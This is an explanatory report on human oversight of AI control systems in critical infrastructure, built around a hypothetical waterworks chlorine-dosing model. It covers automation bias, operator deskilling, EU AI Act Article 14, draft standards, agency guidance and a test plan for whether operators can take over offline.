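Some evidence suggests that this kind of sorting helps. In the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu and colleagues gave one group prioritised alarms and another an unsorted list. During the flood, significantly fewer people in the first group let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, although they set the cooling less accurately. Sorting alarms helped more in the hardest scenario than AI advice did, and it is much simpler to keep running offline.

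### Automation bias

All these times start when somebody notices a problem, and automation bias makes people less likely to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two resulting errors: people miss problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they follow its incorrect advice.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events. Those with a highly reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events that it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two times in three, although the other instruments contradicted it. The aid was a simple program, so this bias can arise without anything as persuasive as a modern language model.

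An operator at a plant has even less reason to doubt the model. If the waterworks model sends one setting a minute and a harmful dose once in 100 days, the operator sees about 144,000 acceptable settings for each harmful one. It is sensible to trust a model with that record, so a warning in the manual is unlikely to change much.

The size of the effect is uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports contradictory earlier results on whether time pressure makes it worse. A provider therefore can't use an error rate from aviation or medicine in the safety case for a waterworks.

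An independent check is more promising than telling operators to stay alert. If the HMI sounds an alarm when the chlorine analyser and the model's prediction disagree, the operator learns of a possible problem without having to suspect the model first. This only works if the model doesn't base its prediction on the same analyser.

### Losing the skill to take over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes takeover harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails. People are bad at watching something that hardly ever goes wrong. They also lose manual skill and practical knowledge of the process if they don't use them. Yet takeover tends to come when the process is behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than someone who runs it by hand every day. Operators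 of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem would not be obvious among the first operators of an automated plant, because they had learned by running the process themselves. Their successors would not have that experience. At Hwaseong, staff who worked there before the AI took over in 2022 presumably still know how to set the coagulant dose by hand, but new recruits may know it only from a manual.

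Evidence on AI specifically is recent. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

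The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors might have missed more. But a fall of six percentage points within months, among specialists who had each done thousands of examinations, is hard to dismiss.

How far this applies to plants depends on the task. The doctors still did every examination themselves and lost some of their ability to spot things, which is similar to an operator no longer noticing an odd trend. An operator whose plant runs itself gets less practice than the doctors did, so the loss could be greater. But a plant can give an out-of-practice operator a card, a calculation and an hour to use them, which a doctor in the middle of an examination doesn't have. The study is decent evidence that operators will get worse at noticing problems, but little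 evidence about whether they can still set a chlorine pump by hand.

People who learn with AI from the start may be worse off. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes an experiment in which students did better in practice when they used generative AI, but then did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never used it. A waterworks that trains recruits only while the model is running could fail to notice a similar gap in their skills until the link fails.

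### A wheel that was too hard to turn

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, an automatic system, to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was conventional software, not AI. The pilots had a manual control that needed no computer, a cockpit wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables.

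The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing's procedure directed, and the first officer tried to turn the wheel by hand. He reported that it didn't work. The stabiliser was already tilted far towards nose-down, and the engines were still near take-off thrust. At that speed, the force of the air made the wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight data suggest that the pilots then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

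On paper, this aircraft had an override, and an inspector who turned the wheel on the ground would have found that it moved. It became too heavy in the very conditions in which the crew needed it. Hand valves can have the same fault. If a closed gate valve 30 centimetres across has 6 bar more pressure on one side than on the other, the water presses the gate against its seat with

0.071 m² × 600,000 Pa = about 42,000 newtons,

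the weight of more than four tonnes. One person may be unable to open it until a small bypass has evened out the pressure, and the time this takes belongs in the budget.

The US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had also assumed pilots would react to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. Boeing kept this assumption even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

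### Who takes the blame

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence mostly shows that they can't, so the rules give false comfort. He wrote that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls the operator in this position a moral crumple zone, because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

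The waterworks could easily fall into this pattern. The provider supplies an override, the utility names a night operator, and both can show an inspector that they have dealt with Article 14. When the model sets a dose too low and the operator misses it among 144,000 good settings, the log shows that a trained person had a working button and didn't press it. This arrangement gives the companies an easy defence but does very little for the public.

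Adding a person does not reliably improve the result either. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the person. The pairs did better when the AI was not the stronger of the two. If that holds in plants, an operator's overrides could become more harmful as the models improve.

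But Green wrote about government decisions, and most of the reviewed studies also concern judgments. Wilson and colleagues distinguish such decisions from machine control, where sensors and actuators form a real loop that a person can join. A waterworks operator who changes the dose can see the chlorine level change within minutes, whereas an official who overrules an algorithm on a welfare claim may never learn who was right. The objection is therefore weaker for a slow process with good instruments. It is close to decisive for the gas vessel, because an operator there would always act too late.

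### Making the operator's role real

Better job design answers part of the objection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* treats oversight as a matter of selection, training and working conditions as well as technology, and mentions a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one possible requirement. A utility could give the night operator something to do besides watch, such as testing the water every two hours and writing down a suitable dose before looking at the model's. This keeps the operator informed about the river and provides a second opinion on the dose. It also takes time, and a utility that bought the AI to cut staff may not want to pay for that time.

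Regular manual practice counters the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator where that isn't possible. If eight waterworks operators each dosed by hand for two hours a fortnight, the works would run without its model for 16 of 336 hours, or about 5% of the time. Dosing might be slightly worse in those hours, but the PLC's limits would still apply. The utility could start in daylight with clear river water, though operators who practised only in those conditions would not learn to dose muddy water, which is harder.

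The most important reply is to measure whether people can take over instead of assuming it. Green would also have agencies produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and companies could justify it afterwards as the best one possible. The problem extends to industrial plants, where, according to a 2026 EEMUA seminar abstract, sites vary in how they show that operators can detect, interpret and act on alarms under real conditions.

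Amazu and colleagues point out that control systems record manual interventions but companies rarely analyse the records. A utility could use these records to find out how long its operators took to respond to real faults, by day and by night, and compare the slowest times with the 72 minutes in the budget. Real takeovers from a good AI will be rare, so the utility would also need drills and experiments.

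Measurement answers Green's criticism only if a bad result has consequences. When operators can't meet the deadline, the provider should stop counting them as protection against that fault and say so in the instructions for use. The utility then knows it needs an automatic trip, a larger tank or a different system, and an investigator has much less reason to blame the person on shift.

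## What standards and authorities ask for

The waterworks provider can build an offline override and measure whether operators use it in time, but Article 14 doesn't specify how much is enough to comply. Companies usually look to technical standards for that. The European standard on human oversight is still a draft, so for now they have to rely on guidance from public agencies and older industry safety standards.

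### How a standard earns a presumption

Under the AI Act, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's requirements into technical ones. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online standards shop's page on the AI quality management standard, explains that once the Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity. An inspector must then assume that the provider complies unless there is evidence otherwise.

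The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard covers, so a provider can't use a quality management standard to show that its override works. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to demonstrate that it meets the law.

If the oversight standard turns out to have no rule on lost connections, that omission could matter more than the one in Article 14. Suppose the waterworks provider follows the cited standard fully and puts its override on a web page. An inspector could still argue that the Article requires an override that works offline, but would first have to overcome the presumption that the system complies. Without a standard, the provider would have to show that the web page meets the Article's requirements.

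Machine makers may use the AI Act's standards until machinery has AI standards of its own. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), if a high-risk AI system in a machine follows those standards, it also benefits from a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. The presumption covers only the machinery requirements for high-risk AI, which the Commission has yet to write. The warehouse robot's maker can't rely on it to show that the emergency stop is good enough.

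The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. A joint standard for lifts or pressure equipment could sensibly include a rule on lost connections, because the people drafting it would know what the equipment does when a signal disappears.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The scope of the draft standard, prEN 18229-3, has changed several times. In December 2025, human oversight shared a planned standard with logging and transparency. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026) still described Part 3 as covering both transparency and oversight. By July, a status list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), showed that each subject had its own part and that all three were under development.

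DIN published the German edition of the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Neither DIN nor the European bodies appear to have announced the outcome by early December. CEN and CENELEC (2025) aimed to make the main AI Act standards available by the end of 2026, a deadline that now looks hard to meet.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that these standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. They would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a waterworks engineer commented in September that the draft should cover lost connections, the first edition could appear without that change, even if the point was good. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry was open to everyone. The process has still attracted criticism, and Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took the matter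 up with the Commission in late November, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

DIN sells the draft, but the table of contents is public. The main clause starts with risk management and has subclauses on identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload and conflict. The gas vessel described earlier looks like a case where such intervention is infeasible, because the operator is always too late.

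The draft then sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. At a waterworks, these could mean checking last night's doses in the morning, responding to a chlorine alarm and watching the HMI. Retrospective review would be a poor choice for chlorine, since customers may already have drunk the water by morning.

A separate part covers measures that the deployer carries out, and it includes a subclause on limits to the residual risk. This could affect the write-block, which is specified by the provider and programmed by the utility. Another subclause covers testing for automation bias. If it requires providers to test, it will help settle whether they must check that oversight works or only make it possible.

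The draft gives disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition a subclause each, about two pages in total. No clause title mentions networks, connections or offline operation, but the text of the clauses on risk scenarios or safe states might still cover a lost connection. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as not specific to any sector, so plant engineers will probably need other standards as well.

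An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being developed. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German enquiry on it ran until 16 February 2026. The guide could influence what engineers regard as normal practice, though it doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity under EU law.

### What the Spanish agency recommends

AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has published a guideline on Article 14, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), which grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. It isn't binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the July 2026 amendments. Its two running examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting public aid, so a plant operator has to work out how the guidance applies to industrial control.

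AESIA gives most of the technical work to the provider. The provider supplies the HMI, the mechanisms for whatever degree of autonomy the deployer chooses, and manuals that explain how to interrupt the system. The deployer chooses and documents the degree of autonomy, runs acceptance tests, and adapts the provider's governance guide to its own staff and procedures. AESIA also asks for the system to record what the AI proposed or did and what the person finally did.

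AESIA oversimplifies paragraph 3 of Article 14 when it summarises it as the provider supplying oversight measures and the deployer implementing them. The paragraph also covers measures that the provider builds into the system, and a utility can't add a stop function to software it doesn't control.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people catch them. In its example, the insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds the mode to work only in a test environment, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. This is a more substantial way to address the duty on automation bias than a warning in a manual.

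AESIA's advice on autonomy fits a waterworks less well. AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even if there are many, and it is wary of systems that act first and let a person reverse the result. This caution is sound because some harm is hard to undo, but the chlorine model would need 1,440 approvals a day. The operator could instead approve a range of doses at the start of each shift, which the PLC would enforce, and separately approve any dose outside that range.

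In its guideline, AESIA calls for a mechanism that immediately deactivates the AI system, whatever its degree of autonomy, and expects a business continuity plan to restore the process that the AI supported. The guideline doesn't cover lost connections, but immediate deactivation during an outage would require a local control or an output that expires automatically.

### What the cyber security agencies recommend

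The December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is much closer to plant practice. Nine agencies from seven countries signed it, including the German and Dutch cyber security authorities. They wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so its main audience is what the AI Act calls deployers.

The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI keeps changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in. The waterworks model could then make small changes by itself, but would have to wait for approval if the analyser's reading didn't match its prediction.

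The agencies recommend a conventional or manual fallback for every process run with AI, and incident plans with steps for when the model fails or someone attacks it.

The agencies come closest to addressing offline takeover in their advice on buying equipment. They tell operators to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site or without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They also tell operators to specify when they can switch AI features off, and to keep that control themselves. A utility that asks only about offline operation could end up with an AI that keeps acting when the internet fails but is no easier to override.

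CISA and ASD's ACSC also prefer arrangements in which the plant sends data out to the AI but gives it no standing access to the plant's network. This raises doubts about the whole design of the invented waterworks, where a cloud model needs access to the network to write a new chlorine dose every minute. The utility could follow the advice by running the model on site, or by having the cloud model send recommendations to a screen outside the plant's network, for an operator to enter by hand.

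The guidance creates no legal obligations, and the agencies describe any action under it as voluntary. It could still influence how people read Article 14, because a provider would find it hard to argue that a fallback is unusual or disproportionate after nine government agencies have recommended one for every AI-run process. A utility can also make the recommendations binding on its supplier by putting them in the purchase contract.

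The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. They warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards required in industrial plants.

### What functional safety standards add

Those strict standards belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Neither gives a presumption of conformity with Article 14, but both include a way to calculate how much protection is enough, which the Article lacks.

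Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without protection, decide how often they could tolerate that harm, and design a safety function to reduce the first frequency to the second. For a function that rarely has to act, safety integrity level 1 means reducing the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 2 by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Engineers commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces the risk by a factor of 10 at most, unless they have good evidence for more.

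Suppose the chlorine model sends a dangerously high dose once a year. The operator misses one in ten, and the automatic cut-off fails one time in a hundred. (These rates are illustrative.)

| Protection | Harm about once in |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10 years |
| Automatic cut-off alone | 100 years |
| Both, with separate analysers | 1,000 years |
| Both, sharing one analyser that causes nearly all the cut-off's failures | 100 years |

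In the last row, the operator adds almost no protection, because the same wrong reading causes both layers to fail. The standards require layers of protection to be independent to avoid such common-cause failures.

That logic conflicts with Article 14. An override that works through the same PLC and analyser as the AI isn't independent, so a safety engineer would give it little or no credit. The provider may have to build it for the AI Act and then leave it out of the safety calculation. A cost-conscious provider might prefer to spend the money on a second automatic cut-off.

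That would be right for a fast and well-understood hazard. But the plant still needs the operator to correct doses that are within the limits but wrong for the day's water. It should therefore set the automatic protection as if there were no operator, and still give the operator an override.

The conflict is harder to resolve when the AI itself provides the protection, as with the gas-monitoring system whose shutdown an operator could reverse under Article 14. IEC 61508 largely avoids this problem because its 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at every integrity level above the lowest.

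The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 is more open to AI. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The waterworks belongs to the second type, where the conflict is small because the operator can shut out the AI without affecting the safety function. A more detailed ISO/IEC series, TS 22440, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

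IEC 61511 also requires a manual way to operate the final valves or switches without going through the safety system's computer, such as an emergency stop button, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. A hard-wired button of this kind doesn't need a network, but it shuts the process down and doesn't let anyone keep running it by hand.

### Whether takeover must work offline

None of these documents plainly requires that a person be able to take over from an AI when the network is down, though some come closer than others.

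| Source | Legal force | Position on offline takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Binding once it applies | No mention, so the duty depends on an argument from general wording |
| prEN 18229-3 (DIN) | No presumption until the Official Journal cites it | No clause title mentions connections |
| Spanish guideline (AESIA) | Not binding | No mention, but the AI must have an immediate off switch |
| Joint guidance (CISA and ASD's ACSC) | Voluntary | Every AI process needs a conventional or manual fallback, and buyers should ask about running without the internet |
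| IEC 61511 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Manual shutdown independent of the safety computer, but no manual operation |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding on new machines from January 2027 | A lost connection must not create a hazard, but no general right to take over |

The joint guidance offers the most support for an offline fallback, but it allows conventional automation instead of manual control. IEC 61511 and the Machinery Regulation also put automatic protection first. These positions fit the limited duty better than they fit a general right to run the plant by hand. If a sound PLC rule takes over when the model's output lapses, the waterworks would satisfy all three on this point.

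The oversight standard would be the best place to settle whether manual takeover must work offline, because it could give providers a clear rule and the legal benefit of following it. A single sentence might be enough to require that the means of intervention work during any foreseeable loss of connection, unless the AI's output lapses and leaves the process safe. Until a standard contains such a rule, a provider should write down why its arrangement is safe offline, since an inspector may ask.

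### Who inspects, and what a breach can cost

National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will carry out the inspections. The EU's AI Office supervises certain AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for critical infrastructure and for products under Annex I. If a large AI company sold a chlorine controller built on its own language model, a national authority would still oversee both the company and the utility that used the controller.

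An authority can demand technical documentation, inspect premises without notice and test the product. For high-risk AI, it can also obtain the training and test data and, if other checks aren't enough, the source code. At the waterworks, it could ask for the specification of the write-block, the provider's analysis of a lost connection and the PLC's record of past overrides. It doesn't have to wait for an accident. People affected by an infringement can complain to it, as Eduverse's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, notes, so a customer who fell ill after a night of bad dosing could prompt an inquiry.

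The maximum fine for breaching most provider and deployer duties, including those on human oversight, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Eduverse and Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a guide for businesses, both give these figures. The maximum for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies, and the lower for small and medium-sized companies and, since July 2026, for somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

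If the waterworks provider has a turnover of €100 million and counts as a small mid-cap, its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €3 million. If it has too many employees to qualify as a small mid-cap, the maximum is €15 million.

An authority can fine the provider and can also order it to withdraw the model from the market. Withdrawal may worry the provider more, because it would lose every customer at once. A town-owned utility may face less financial pressure, because each Member State decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

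The AI Act's fines don't apply to the warehouse robot's maker. When the European Union moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, it left the Act's penalty article out of the short list of provisions that still apply there. The Machinery Regulation leaves penalties to the Member States, so the penalty for an override that stops working when the Wi-Fi fails will depend on which country's authority finds the fault.

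## Testing takeover before deployment

Market surveillance authorities mostly inspect products that are already on sale. For AI in critical infrastructure, the Act leaves it mostly to the provider to check before then whether a human can take over, for example whether the night operator at a waterworks can take over from the dosing model.

### Who has to show what

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale or into service. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) analyses which procedure applies to which system. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure use internal control, which means they assess themselves without a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has approved for such assessments).

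The European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) requires checks that a provider could do entirely at a desk. The provider must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine the technical documentation against the requirements, and verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match that documentation.

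Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. The technical file must contain an assessment of the oversight measures, along with signed and dated test reports. Neither rule explicitly requires an operator to take part in the tests. The waterworks provider could run its stop command 1,000 times by script without a person at the screen. That is hard to reconcile with the word "effectively" in Article 14, but an authority would notice only if it asked for the file.

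The amended text on EUR-Lex lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps use a simplified form for the technical file. The Commission has to design the form, and leaving out the test reports would be a mistake.

The obvious weakness of internal control is that a company with a delivery date judges its own override. Outside assessors have less reason to be lenient, although the providers they assess pay them. The European Union (2024) allows the Commission to require outside assessment for critical infrastructure too, after the Commission considers how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission will have little evidence of how well internal control works until providers have completed some assessments.

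Lifts and pressure equipment follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticised several of these procedures for omitting an audit of the manufacturer's quality management. The July amendments now require that assessment. They also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The oversight standard is still in draft, so manufacturers can't use that option yet.

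The warehouse robot's maker follows the Machinery Regulation instead. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the regulation requires an outside assessment when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function.

Article 26 does not explicitly require the utility to test the takeover before switching the model on, but the utility has good reason to, because the provider has probably never seen the pump room. Buyers usually secure such tests by writing them into the purchase contract and holding back part of the price until the system passes.

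### Factory and site acceptance tests

Companies that buy industrial control systems already test them before putting them into service. In a factory acceptance test, the supplier connects the finished equipment to a computer that simulates the plant, and the customer watches it work before delivery. In a site acceptance test, they repeat the important checks after installation, with the real pumps, wiring and staff.

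For the waterworks, the factory test can cover everything that depends on software. The testers can check that the PLC shuts out the model after 130 seconds without a valid message, that it rejects old messages that a gateway keeps repeating, and that the write-block holds. A fault found at this stage might take an afternoon to fix.

The site test finds other kinds of fault. An electrician may have wired the "hand" and "auto" positions the wrong way round, the alarm may be inaudible beside the main pumps, or the key to the pump room may be in the day manager's desk, where the night shift can't get it.

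CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar progression for AI. Operators should test first on equipment built for testing, where crude tests allow quick changes, then on realistic systems that include actual hardware. They should continue in the live plant only after sufficient testing on those systems. The agencies also advise asking vendors whether their own tests covered dependencies such as operating system versions and communication protocols.

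The provider of a cloud model can change it between the two tests, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a pump controller. The contract should require the same version for both tests, and the test reports should record the version number.

### Checklists and experiments

Acceptance tests traditionally establish whether equipment works. Whether a person can oversee an AI with it is harder to establish, and Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two contrasting approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

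An auditor can turn Article 14 into a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists or whether someone has told the operator about automation bias. This is quick and affordable for a small company. But a plant could tick every item and still have an operator who never notices a bad dose. Adding items about the operator's skills, shifts and training, or wording existing items more specifically, doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor could always add more items or more detail.

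In an experiment, real overseers supervise the AI for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect its errors, intervene when necessary and replace bad outputs with good ones. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two versions of the alarm screen. Experiments provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to run them, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Several studies may be necessary for a reliable conclusion.

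Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. That rule would miss the worst cases, where the checklist result is clear but misleading. A waterworks can truthfully answer yes to "Is there a stop button?" even if nobody there can reach the button in time.

It would be better to choose between a checklist and an experiment based on what each item depends on. A checklist is enough for things that are either present or absent, such as the paper instructions or a sign-in that works offline. The provider should run an experiment wherever it relies on a person to notice, decide or act before a deadline. The draft oversight standard may move in this direction, since it has a subclause on testing for automation bias.

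The testing is manageable if the provider and the utilities divide the work. Because the utilities will all use the same screen, the provider can recruit operators from several of them and test on a simulator whether they notice wrong doses. Each utility then only has to time the steps that differ at its own site, such as walking to the pump and closing the valve.

### How the US nuclear regulator judges manual actions

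American nuclear plants have combined checklists and trials for years. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for both main and backup safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to separate such equipment with fire barriers, or with distance and sprinklers. Some plants instead relied on sending operators to work valves and breakers by hand, without the NRC's approval. In 2002, the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules, though it accepted that manual action could sometimes be good enough.

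The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, explains how the agency's staff can assess such actions. It isn't binding and covers work outside the control room during a fire, but most of it would also apply to a waterworks.

The guide separates feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew succeeds once in three attempts, the action is feasible but not proven reliable. To show feasibility, at least one randomly chosen crew with minimum staffing has to perform the action in a timed test, from the first sign of trouble to the check that the action worked.

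The NRC also warns against "preconditioning", or making the demonstration too easy. Testers shouldn't pick the most recently trained crew or gather the tools beforehand. A valve handwheel that is usually stiff should be left that way for the test. People who might be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds should start from there.

Even an honest demonstration leaves out conditions such as smoke, a jammed door or a slower colleague, so a reliable takeover requires spare time. In 2004, a panel of six experts considered how much. In one of their examples, two operators directed from the control room were assumed to realign a cooling system in 24 minutes. The experts estimated that this would take between about a quarter longer and nearly twice as long in a real fire. They agreed that the time available should be at least double the demonstrated time.

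The NRC includes this factor of two only as an illustration. It reflects a small panel's judgement about fires, so it may be wrong for a waterworks, but it is a better starting point than no margin.

The waterworks would just meet the requirement, because doubling the 35-minute response in the earlier time budget gives 70 minutes and the tank allows 72. The operator therefore has to finish within 36 minutes in a test. At the gas vessel, the response takes longer than the time available even before it is doubled.

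When a demonstration fails, the NRC suggests changing the route, moving equipment closer or using more people, then trying again. If that doesn't work, the plant needs another form of protection. The records can be substantial. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation based on the NRC's guide, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment and plans of the fire areas.

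### A test plan for the waterworks

The tests below start with the least risky, and each depends on the ones before it, so nobody should cut cables until the switch to manual works. The two companies should agree on the pass criteria in writing before they begin, or they will be tempted to accept whatever result they get. The figures are illustrative, and chlorine levels are in milligrams per litre.

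| Test | Measurement | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to manual in normal running | Jump in the chlorine pump's rate; AI commands that get through in the next 10 minutes | Jump below 1%; no commands |
| Cut the internet | Time from the last valid message to the alarm; chlorine leaving the tank until noon the next day | 130 seconds; never below 0.5 |
| Cut the plant network as well | Time until the operator controls the dose from the local panel | 36 minutes |
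| Switch off the PLC as well | Error in the hand-set dose; time until disinfected water leaves the works again | 10%; 3 hours |
| Insert wrong AI outputs without warning | Time until the operator rejects each one; correct outputs rejected by mistake | 36 minutes, with no misses; at most 1 in 10 |
| Stop the AI mid-action | AI commands that take effect after the stop; chlorine leaving the tank over the next 2 hours | None; never below 0.5 |
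| Hand control back | Times the model resumes without approval in 20 restarts; speed of the change in dose | None; within the PLC's limit |

The tester should switch to manual control when the model's output would change the dose. If the model's dose happens to match the operator's, the tester can't tell whether the write-block works.

The three disconnection tests follow the depths of disconnection described earlier. The internet must stay cut off through the morning rise in demand. While it is cut off, the operator should sign out and back in, because an open session can hide a dependence on head office. During the PLC test, the outlet valve closes and the town draws on its six-hour reservoir, so stopping after three hours leaves half the water. Before the operator turns the switch to "hand", the testers should check that the safety instrumented system can still shut off the pump in that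 position.

Sending wrong outputs is the part of the plan closest to an experiment on oversight. The testers can send them from a laptop connected between the gateway and the PLC, then remove it so that no function for producing errors stays in the plant. Before sending them, the testers narrow the PLC's limits to doses between 0.7 and 1.2. When the river is clear, these doses leave between 0.5 and 1.0 in the water, so a missed error does no harm. For example, a test dose might jump to 1.15 when nothing in the river has changed.

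They should also insert unusual but correct outputs. An operator who rejects everything would otherwise get full marks.

It is hard to keep the tests a surprise. Harmful doses are rare in service, but an operator who has already seen four in one day will be watching for a fifth, so the trials have to be spread out. With eight operators and one trial each per fortnight, 60 trials take 15 weeks. The operators should know that unannounced tests will happen and that the results won't count against them, but they shouldn't know when the tests will take place. A supervisor who does know has to be on site to end the trial if a real problem occurs.

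An operator may stop the model partway through an action. Suppose the model is raising the flow from 400 to 500 cubic metres an hour and the chlorine pump from 320 to 400 grams an hour. If the operator stops it after the flow command but before the pump command, the pump stays at 320 grams an hour, too little for the higher flow. Testers should therefore press the stop button at several points in the sequence, including between the two commands.

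To test handing control back to the model, the testers restore the internet connection, restart the gateway and cycle the PLC's power, in different orders. The model must stay locked out until the operator approves its return.

### What 60 clean trials show

Suppose the operators catch all 60 wrong outputs. Their true failure rate could still be above zero. If they miss a fraction *p* of errors and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is

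(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a run with no failures even less likely. Unless *n* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Sixty trials without a missed error show only that the operators miss fewer than about one error in 20. If the trials are independent, 29 without a miss would be enough to support the tenfold risk reduction that safety engineers usually allow for an operator's response. No realistic number of human trials would support a thousandfold reduction.

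With one failure in 60 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 8%, and the testers would need 93 trials in total with only that one failure to bring it back to 5%. They must not discard the failed trial or keep restarting the count until they get a run with no failures. If they fix the cause, for example by redesigning the alarm, they can fairly start a new count because they are testing a different system, but they should keep the old result in the file.

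Machines are much easier to test repeatedly than people. At three minutes a trial, a script can cut the link to a PLC 300 times in 15 hours. The cuts should come at different points in the model's cycle and under different loads, because software usually produces the same result from the same inputs.

Testing one crew isn't enough, because the calculation assumes that each trial is independent, which isn't true if the same people do all of them. If seven of the eight operators catch every error and the eighth catches none, testing one of the seven in all 60 trials would produce a perfect record, although the waterworks would miss one error in eight. A well-trained crew also learns what the tests look like, so its 40th trial is easier than its first.

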